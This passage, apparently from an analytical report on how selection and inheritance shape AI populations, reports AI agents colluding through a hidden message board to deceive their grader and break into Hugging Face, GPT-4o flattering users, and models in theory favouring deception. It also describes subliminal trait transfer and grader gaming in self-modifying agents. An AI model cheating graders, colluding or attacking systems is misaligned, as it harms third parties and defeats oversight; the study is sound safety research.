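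The researchers ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. With every model, the whole population came to use a single letter. This happened by the fifteenth round for all but the oldest model, Llama 2, which took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

Over many games, some letters won much more often than others. If the agents had no preference between the letters, each should have won about equally often. For some models, the imbalance appeared even though agents with empty memories showed no detectable preference among the ten letters.

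To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Over 10,000 trials, agents running on Llama 3.1 with empty memories chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is within the range of chance. They still showed no clear preference after one round, when they chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, but after two rounds they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time.

The preference came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. This gave M a small lead, so agents who chose M matched their partners more often. Because agents nearly always stayed with a letter that had just worked, the lead grew.

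Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups because collective biases are hard to predict from isolated agents, though their results suggest that tests of single agents can reveal such a bias if the testers know which histories to try. Each agent had the bias from the start but showed it only in response to particular histories, and the researchers found it by giving single agents those histories. There are 1,024 possible histories with two letters and five remembered rounds, and 10 billion with ten letters. Conversations between working agents vary far more, so running a group and watching it is often the only practical way to find the histories that matter.

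#### Committed minorities

In a further experiment, the researchers started with a population that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. When there were enough of these committed agents, they converted everyone else. The threshold ranged from 2 per cent of the population for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2, compared with about 25 per cent in a similar experiment with people. Displacing the letter that a model's agents tended to favour required more committed agents. With Llama 3.1, a population that started with the less favoured letter switched to the other without any committed agents.

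A tiny minority of committed agents can therefore reverse a convention in one of these populations. Selection would need many generations to make such a rare variant the majority, unless its advantage was very large. Here the committed agents remained as rare as before, and only the behaviour of the others changed.

These experiments used older models, identical agents and meaningless letters, so their numbers can't be assumed to apply to deception or any other trait that users care about. They do show that agents can converge on a behaviour without selection among agents, and that this behaviour need not be one they initially preferred.

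### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of spread by communication occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in computer security broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

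OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some of them had tasks that, unknown to the testers, were impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat they found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board over about five days. They worked together to deceive the program that graded them, which led to the attack, in which about 700 took part. The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. Agents that first found the board during the attack also joined in very quickly.

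The number of attackers grew because agents read the board and changed what they were doing. The growth looks like a trait sweeping through a population, but it was not selection, because nobody made extra copies of the agents that joined or removed the ones that stayed out. Lewontin's condition of unequal copying therefore did not hold. OpenAI did start further batches of agents while the board was active, but the investigators do not suggest that it did so because of what earlier agents had done.

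About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, so selection also had little variation in weights to act on. Deleting the 700 and starting new agents on the same model would probably have produced 700 more that joined as soon as they found the board. Closing the board would have stopped the spread, at least until the agents found another channel.

Training may have contributed before the incident, but the investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose during training. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from the board. If so, gradient training produced a tendency that every copy of the model shared, and communication then triggered it in hundreds of copies at once.

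OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but only 1,200 of them used the board, so 700 out of 1,200 does not measure how many agents in general would join such an attack. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and these agents made mistakes that took some time to notice.

### Testing more than one model at a time

Testing one agent alone might have revealed that it was willing to cheat, but not what a group of such agents could do by cheating. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the board reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but gave the others useful information, which an agent working alone has no opportunity to do.

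In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will increasingly interact. They argue that making each system safe does not guarantee that a group of them will be safe, because errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across many, and agents that faithfully serve different people can still conflict. They recommend tests for dangerous abilities that appear only in groups, and simulations for observing selection pressures.

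Such simulations take a lot of computation when every agent is a live language model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a method for the naming game that needs less. The researchers took four models' recorded probabilities of choosing each word, given what an agent remembers, and had simple programs choose words with those probabilities. This let them run large populations for up to 100,000 rounds. The method needs a complete table of responses, which is feasible for two words and a short memory but not for agents that write to each other freely.

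In the industry whose customers moved to model D, the four models never communicated and each behaved as it always had, so group tests would not have detected the change. Detecting it requires figures on how much each model is used, which the companies that run the models are best placed to collect.

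## How traits pass from one AI system to the next

Selection can spread a trait only if the trait survives copying. Animals and plants inherit traits mainly through genes, but an AI system can acquire them from an earlier system through at least six channels, some of which cross between lineages.

| Channel | What passes on | Faithfulness | Can traits cross between lineages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The whole model | Exact | No |
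| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, with adjustments | Usually high, with occasional wide side effects | Only through the training examples |
| Merging | A combination of two or more models' weights | Uncertain | Yes |
| Distillation | One model's outputs | Varies with the trait and the training settings | Yes |
| Training on text by earlier models | A mixture of many models' outputs | Low for any one ancestor | Yes |
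| Shared prompts, memories and tools | Text and computer code | Exact for the text, variable for its effect | Yes |

### Copied weights and fine-tuning

An exact copy of a model's weights preserves every trait that depends on them. But developers often make a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This rounding can alter behaviour slightly.

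Full fine-tuning can change every one of a model's weights. In a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and for each grid W the method gives:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

Training adjusts two narrow grids, B and A, whose width r is the adapter's rank, and α controls the size of the change. For a grid with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can alter about 16.8 million numbers, whereas an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536.

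A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, especially when it is trained with adapters, but training for one trait can alter many others. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. Developers therefore need to retest a model's other traits after fine-tuning it for one purpose.

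### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers can state which model they started from. They used these statements to draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. Some other lines are nearly 40 generations deep.

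The researchers treated each model's metadata, a short record of its licence, task, languages and other details, as if it were DNA. They compared the words in these records. Models from the same family had much more similar records than models picked at random, so the recorded traits roughly meet Godfrey-Smith's test for inheritance.

However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 features, and ten of them change at random in each child. Each child differs from the parent in ten features, but the two children differ from each other in nearly twenty, because the same feature rarely changes in both. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if the same changes tend to occur in both siblings.

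Licences tend to change in the same direction from parent model to child. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually from a restrictive or commercial licence to a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden this. The stated task changed in 23 per cent of pairs. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English, and the parent's documentation was on average about twice as long as the child's.

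In the Price equation, these changes belong in the transmission term because they occur between parent and child. They would make the average licence more permissive even if developers fine-tuned models under every licence equally often. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain why licences become more permissive. Such pressures can therefore change a population through how people alter models, as well as through which models they choose to copy.

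The study measured what developers wrote about their models, not how the models behaved, so it gives no mutation rate for a trait such as honesty. Part of the likeness between siblings may also come from Hugging Face tagging fine-tuned models with the name of their parent, since siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it. The weights of many of these models are public, so a researcher could avoid both problems by giving parents, children and siblings the same behavioural tests.

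### Merging

A developer can also merge models, for example by averaging the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned versions of one base model. The merged model has two parents, so a trait can pass from one lineage into another, as in sexual reproduction. But averaging the weights does not necessarily average the behaviour. If one parent invents answers in 2 per cent of tasks and the other in 10 per cent, the merged model may invent them in more or less than 6 per cent.

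Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent, and left them out when comparing related models. They expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network. Counting separate lineages would then make little sense.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a company can distil from a competitor's model. The student learns to imitate patterns in the outputs, such as flattering the user.

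In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can also acquire a teacher model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats. When the researchers later ask for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat far more often than it did before training.

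Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to share a base model. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, summarise the explanation, which depends on gradient training. Suppose a developer gives a teacher a trait by moving its weights in a particular direction. This also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. If a student starts with the weights the teacher had before this change, learning to imitate those numbers will move its weights partly in the same direction, so it will acquire some of the trait. If the student starts with different weights, learning the same numbers may move them in a direction that has no effect on the trait.

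Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Two companies that build on the same open base model could therefore pass hidden traits between their models more easily than two companies that train their own base models.

#### How reliable the transfer is

Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank of the LoRA adapter, and that it disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that transfer was entirely an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues traced the rise and fall to the learning rate. The earlier experiments had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank increased.

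The amount of data also made a large difference. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. For the higher-rank students, repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was less effective than training on new ones.

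Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and few lists to learn from can memorise them. With fewer weights or more lists, the easiest way to fit the data may be a small general change that brings the preference with it. Their correction is convincing because they reproduced the earlier rise and fall before removing it. But their percentages are closer to a worst case than to an average, because for each set-up they reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer.

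How strongly a trait is inherited can depend on the developer's training settings as much as on the trait itself, and it can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. After the training, 97.9 per cent of its answers about animals contained the word "wolf" under the same prompt. Under a prompt that identified it as Qwen, 0.9 per cent did, compared with 8.9 per cent before the training. Testing with only the second prompt would have suggested that the preference had not passed on.

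Most of these experiments concern simple preferences. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, report that prompting the teacher to hold a preference transferred it meaningfully in only one of the four models they tested. Prompting failed to transfer a more complex attitude, that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences can also pass between models that process images, through an unrelated task involving pictures of numbers. These results establish that a hidden channel exists, but not how often it transmits traits such as deception.

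### Text that other models write or choose

Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote, some of it generated for training and some collected from the web. A new model trained on this mixture learns from many earlier models, often unknown ones. A quirk found in only one of them will probably be diluted, but the new model could keep a habit that many of them share.

Some preferences can pass between quite different models through ordinary text. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model with a particular preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer that referred to the subject of the preference. Student models from other families, trained on the remaining answers, still acquired the preference, an effect called phantom transfer.

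Jürß and Liò looked for the traces that the filters had missed. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then found the 20 terms closest to this average in a vocabulary of 780. When the unbiased model was a version of the same teacher, these terms included one related to the true preference in 97 per cent of cases, and one related to any given wrong preference in 7 per cent. When they compared with other models instead, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent.

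So the filtered answers still contained traces of meaning, which a different model can learn because it uses the same language. Lists of numbers contain no such meaning, which would explain why they pass on traits best between models with the same base. However, all the answers in the phantom-transfer datasets came from one biased teacher, so the effect could be much weaker in a mixture of text from many sources.

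A model can even influence another model without writing anything for it. Feng and colleagues tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with existing pairs of answers, one better and one worse. For each pair, a program calculates how much the instruction "You really love owls" increases a model's preference for the better answer. Student models trained on the pairs with the largest increases came to favour owls, although nobody had written the answers with owls in mind. Companies already use models to filter training data and to judge which answers are better, so a model's leanings could also pass to its successors this way. However, Feng and colleagues were deliberately trying to transmit a preference, and ordinary filtering may have a much smaller effect.

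### Shared prompts, memories and tools

Agents can share prompts, notes and computer code without training. The copies are exact, and agents from any lineage can use them, but their effect depends on the model that reads them. In the naming game, for example, models with similar records of past rounds came to prefer different letters. Tools are more predictable, because a program that searches a database does the same thing whichever agent runs it.

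An agent can pass a discovery directly to the next agent through shared notes. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In Darwinian evolution, by contrast, a useful habit spreads only as those that have it leave more copies of themselves. In the company whose managers liked confident reports, the prompt took fourteen nights to spread from 1 per cent of the agents to 99 per cent. If the company had put the prompt into a memory that every agent reads, it could have reached all of them in one night.

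In a companion paper, Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation. In agent-directed adaptation, AI systems themselves choose what to change.

### Self-design

In self-design, AI systems design their successors. AI already does part of the work in AI research. Feng and colleagues used AI, mainly Anthropic's Claude, to write code and to launch and monitor their experiments, but not to propose hypotheses. Harris used ChatGPT to brainstorm and to help with the proofs in his paper on self-design, and checked the results himself. These are only two projects, and people still directed the research in both.

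Self-design changes what selection has to work on. Mutations in DNA have no aim, and if they are large, they can ruin the offspring of a very fit parent. Harris gives a formula for this in a population whose fitness falls off in a bell shape around an ideal design:

growth per generation = peak fitness × (2 ÷ (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here d is the number of traits that mutate, and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the width of the peak. Suppose two traits mutate. If the peak fitness is 4 and the peak is as wide as a typical mutation, ν is 1 and the population grows by a factor of 1.53 per generation. A peak half as high but ten times as wide gives a factor of 1.81, so the less fit but more robust design takes over. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Similarly, an excellent AI model whose modified versions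 usually fail could lose out to a plainer model that is easier to modify.

An AI system that designs its successor can make large, deliberate changes. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a tree of programs. The tree starts with one program, and every later program has one parent. Each program proposes possible successors with certain probabilities. People can't control those proposals, but they control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program gets.

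For example, suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and proposes successor A three-quarters of the time and successor B one-quarter of the time. One unit of the first program becomes 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B. If A's fitness is 1 and B's is 3, each will have 1.5 units of descendants in the next generation.

#### The lineage exponent

A program that does well at first can have successors that do badly. Suppose programs A and B start with equal shares of the population. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

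| Generation | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 84% | 1.84 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99.4% | 1.99 |

Mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.25 in one generation, even though people give more computing power to A, the fitter program. Fisher's theorem doesn't apply because A's successors don't inherit its advantage.

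Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation over a very long time:

lineage exponent = limit of (lineage size after s generations)^(1/s) as s grows

A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. If one lineage has a higher exponent than all the others together, its share approaches 100 per cent.

Growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is the geometric mean of its fitness. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows fourfold every two generations, so its growth factor is 2, although its average fitness is 2.5. A lineage with a constant fitness of 2.2 grows 4.84-fold in the same time and would displace it.

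A program's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes everything the program will ever produce. It can be lower, and Harris gives an example in which this narrows the population to fewer and fewer lines of descent. The first program has a fitness of 1. Half its successors have a fitness of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, and in each later generation fitness rises or falls by half as much as in the one before. Descendants of the better successor can approach a fitness of 2, but those of the worse one can never exceed 1, so its branch eventually shrinks to a negligible share. The same happens to every later branch that starts with a drop in fitness, so in the long run only the line that improved at every step keeps a lasting share.

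The successful line in this example improves at every step, but in other trees the best line may first have to pass through worse designs, as B's did.

#### The locking condition

Harris's proof that fitness approaches its highest reachable level assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of leaving a locked copy, which can produce only copies of itself.

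A weaker condition would be that every program has at least a chance η of proposing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η times the best reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the best reachable fitness is 2, that minimum is 0.2, and mean fitness may keep rising and falling forever. An equally fit successor, unlike a locked copy, can still have bad successors of its own.

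Locking works because the fittest locked programs outgrow the rest of the population. With the same numbers, η = 0.1 and a best reachable fitness of 2, the group of locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Everything outside this group grows by a factor of at most 1.9. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't grow faster than that. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so the part that stays outside grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The locked group therefore eventually takes over. The same argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999, so the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to a fitness of 2.

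The theorem does not specify how long the locked group takes to dominate. If the group starts at 1 per cent of the population and grows by a factor of 1.95 per generation while everything else grows by a factor of 1.9, it needs about 354 generations to reach 99 per cent. At one generation every three months, that would take about 88 years. The model also treats the population as infinitely divisible, so even a design that its parent proposes once in a trillion times gets a tiny share, which can then grow. A real population of a few thousand systems would probably never produce that design.

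If fitness has no upper limit, locking does not prevent large numbers of failures. A new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all the older locked copies, and most of those offspring may have zero fitness. If such breakthroughs keep occurring, a large part of the population can repeatedly have zero fitness, even as mean fitness rises without limit.

Fitness is also different from usefulness to people. Harris proves that if usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, its average settles at whatever level goes with the highest fitness. This doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by a single bad program, because rare bad programs can keep appearing even when average usefulness is high.

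### Capability and deception in Harris's model

Harris applies the theorem to systems that can gain computing power in two ways, by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that the two contributions add:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

He also assumes that the two traits pass on independently, so a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both contributions then rise to their highest reachable levels.

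Suppose capability can add at most 5 to fitness and deception at most 2. The population's mean fitness approaches 7, which requires the maximum of both. Once it reaches 6.9, deception must be contributing at least 1.9 on average, because capability can't supply more than 5. High capability therefore doesn't make a system honest if deception still gains it extra resources.

Selection favours the level of deception that wins the most resources, which may not be the highest level. If mild flattery wins more than elaborate lies, the population will settle on mild flattery. If people detect and punish all deception, honesty wins the most and spreads instead. Harris suggests using automatic scores to decide which systems reproduce, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges in particular.

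The result doesn't depend much on adding the two contributions, since both would also reach their maximum if fitness were their product. But it does require deception to increase the fitness of the most capable systems. Suppose weak systems have a fitness of 1 if honest and 3 if deceptive, while strong systems, which people examine more closely, have a fitness of 5 if honest and 4 if deceptive. The population then converges on strong, honest systems, even though deception helps the weak ones.

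The assumption that capability and deception are independent is harder to justify. A system that misreports its results may mislead whoever uses them to design the next system, which could make its successors less capable. It might then be impossible for a system to be both maximally capable and maximally deceptive. But the two traits could also increase together, if the planning ability that makes a system good at research also makes it good at deception. Establishing which is more common would require measuring both traits in parent systems and their successors.

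The model leaves out merging and communication, both of which let traits cross between lineages. If a developer trains an honest AI system on a deceptive system's outputs, deception can spread even though the deceptive lineage has gained no resources. Lineage exponents would then no longer predict which traits last. In the model, a program's fitness also can't change when people learn from experience or when a better competitor appears. In reality, evaluators who discovered a common deception could start to penalise it.

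Harris's result therefore supports the claim that selection will favour deception as long as deception is an advantage among the most capable systems and their designs can combine it with capability. The model does not estimate how likely these conditions are.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working example of selection among systems that modify themselves. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the change was an improvement. Nobody found a practical way to build one, so Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains.

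The agents in this system write software. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and chooses some of them as parents in each round. The parents modify their own code to produce new agents. The system adds some of these to the archive and discards the rest.

The archive protects against bad changes much as locking does, because a failed successor doesn't replace its parent. It also lets the system return to an older agent and try a different branch. Unlike Harris's locked copies, archived agents don't multiply until the system chooses them again.

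Testing is more practical than proof, but it can reward the wrong change. If an agent altered its code so that a test recorded a success that never happened, the change could enter the archive along with improvements. Later agents would inherit it, and each round of selection by the same test would favour it further.

An agent's own score may also be a poor predictor of how well its descendants perform, as A's was in the table. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a later system by Wang and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that accounts for this by guiding its search by the productivity of whole branches, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. This resembles selection by lineage exponent, except that the system has to estimate a branch's future from limited evidence.

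In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could change their own code, but the researchers fixed the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. People therefore controlled selection while the agents supplied the variation, as in Harris's model. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also let agents change the procedure they use to modify themselves. A single change to that procedure can affect every later modification in the same branch.

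## What decides which AI systems are copied

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses one fixed rule to choose parents. A version of a commercial model, however, spreads only if its developer releases it, customers adopt it and somebody keeps paying for the computers it runs on. The people making these decisions rely on different evidence.

### Who chooses, and what they go by

| Who chooses | What they go by | How sharply they choose |
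|---|---|---|
| Developers picking a version to release | Test scores, staff impressions, trials with a few users | Very sharply: they may keep one version out of twenty or more |
| Operators of public leaderboards | Test results or visitors' votes | Moderately: a low rank costs a model attention but doesn't remove it |
| Organisations buying AI services | Price, published scores, their own trials | Sharply for one contract, less so across a market where buyers want different things |
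| Individual users | How well an answer suits them at the time | Slightly with each choice, but the choices add up |
| Managers allotting computing power | Demand, cost, expected revenue | Anything from slightly to completely, since a model without computers can't run |

Buyers and users can choose only among the versions that developers release. If a developer discards its most honest version before release, no user can favour it. Developers therefore control selection among their own candidate versions, while buyers and users mostly affect selection between companies.

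OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer evaluates a candidate model before releasing it. Staff run automatic tests of its mathematics, programming and conversation. Experienced employees talk to it at length and judge whether it feels right, and others check its safety. If it still looks like an improvement, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings and behaviour.

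At that time, a bad test result could stop an OpenAI launch mainly if it concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented answers, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. Testing for a trait selects against it only if the results affect which version is released.

### Selection on an imperfect score

Every chooser in the table relies on signs of quality that can be wrong. The effect is easiest to calculate for a score with two parts:

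score = usefulness + appearance

Appearance means any inherited feature that raises the score without helping anyone, such as a confident tone or a knack for the format of the test. Suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed across a large batch of models, with a variance of 4 for usefulness and 1 for appearance. The variance of the score is then 5. The formula for correlated traits gives the share of each part in any gain:

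usefulness gained per point of score = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

appearance gained per point of score = 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

If the developer keeps the top tenth, the average score rises by 1.755 standard deviations, or 3.92 points. If the copies are exact, the next generation is 3.14 points more useful and 0.78 points better at looking useful.

The result changes if the models become equally useful, for instance because they can all do everything the test requires. The developer still keeps the top tenth each time, but usefulness has less effect on which models those are.

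| Variance of usefulness | Gain in score | Gain in usefulness | Gain in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.92 | 3.14 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.39 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

In the last row, the score still rises almost half as much as in the first, but all of the gain comes from appearance. Appearance also grows more than twice as fast as before, because a useful but plain model can no longer beat an impressive one. A developer who looks only at the score would see progress slow and might select more strictly in response, which would increase appearance further.

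Selecting strictly on a poor score can be worse than selecting loosely on a good one. If the variance were 12 for appearance and 4 for usefulness, keeping the top tenth of systems would add 1.8 points of usefulness and 5.3 of appearance. Keeping the top half on the original score would add 1.4 points of usefulness and only 0.4 of appearance.

Real scores also contain luck, which inflates published results but, unlike appearance, doesn't build up over generations.

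### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators use the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited records of two million such contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the operators let a few companies test many unnamed versions at once and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions tested by Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 by Google and none by academic laboratories.

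The best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard deviations above their true level by luck alone. To measure the effect of luck on the Arena, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation due to luck is about 11 points, and a company that entered 27 identical models could publish a score about 22 points too high.

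The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in their own tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point gap is larger than luck would usually produce, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. The simulations are less helpful, because the paper puts the benefit at roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another.

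The models that Arena voters prefer may not be more useful for other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. This gain came from training one model, but a company that chose among finished versions by their Arena scores would also favour those that are good at Arena-style requests.

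The operators also decide how often each model appears. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of all contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent. Developers whose models appear more often get more of the data that improves Arena scores, so an early lead can help them stay ahead.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena and so has an interest in the outcome. They disclose this, and the test with identical models is simple enough for a rival to repeat. A larger doubt is how much the leaderboard affects what people copy. The paper notes that the version on the public leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. If a company enters one version and sells another, the winning version serves as advertising, and its traits may never spread.

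### GPT-4o and its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

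The release process then failed to screen out the trait. The automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released it.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. So a trait that did well in a small trial lasted less than a week in general use. The company later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

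OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison 2025), and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Doing so would penalise flattery that people soon tire of, but not a manner that some people come to love, as some users came to love GPT-4o's.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users objected strongly and the company restored it for paying subscribers. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the removal. About a third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 per cent as a companion. Lai also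 collected over 40,000 posts with the campaign hashtag #keep4o, and a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before, so these users weren't defending it. Not all of them wanted a companion, either. OpenAI (2026) reported that some subscribers had asked for more time to move creative work to another model. But users' attachment had clearly become one reason a model was kept running.

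It did so for about six months. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on any given day. That figure probably understates its appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) adds that the company wanted to focus its resources on the models that most customers used. OpenAI also retired newer models, including GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

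The campaign to save GPT-4o continued on 7 October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API then, but the company planned to withdraw the oldest version on 23 October. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on the trade website Digital Matters, gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o's API access ends.

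If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, users could also decide whether the model continues to be copied. At present they can plead for it, but only OpenAI can run it. With the weights, a few thousand devoted users could keep copying a variant that almost everyone else had abandoned. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were already trying to recreate the model. If such imitations succeed, GPT-4o's manner could persist after the model and its descendants are no longer in use.

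### Training models to win an audience

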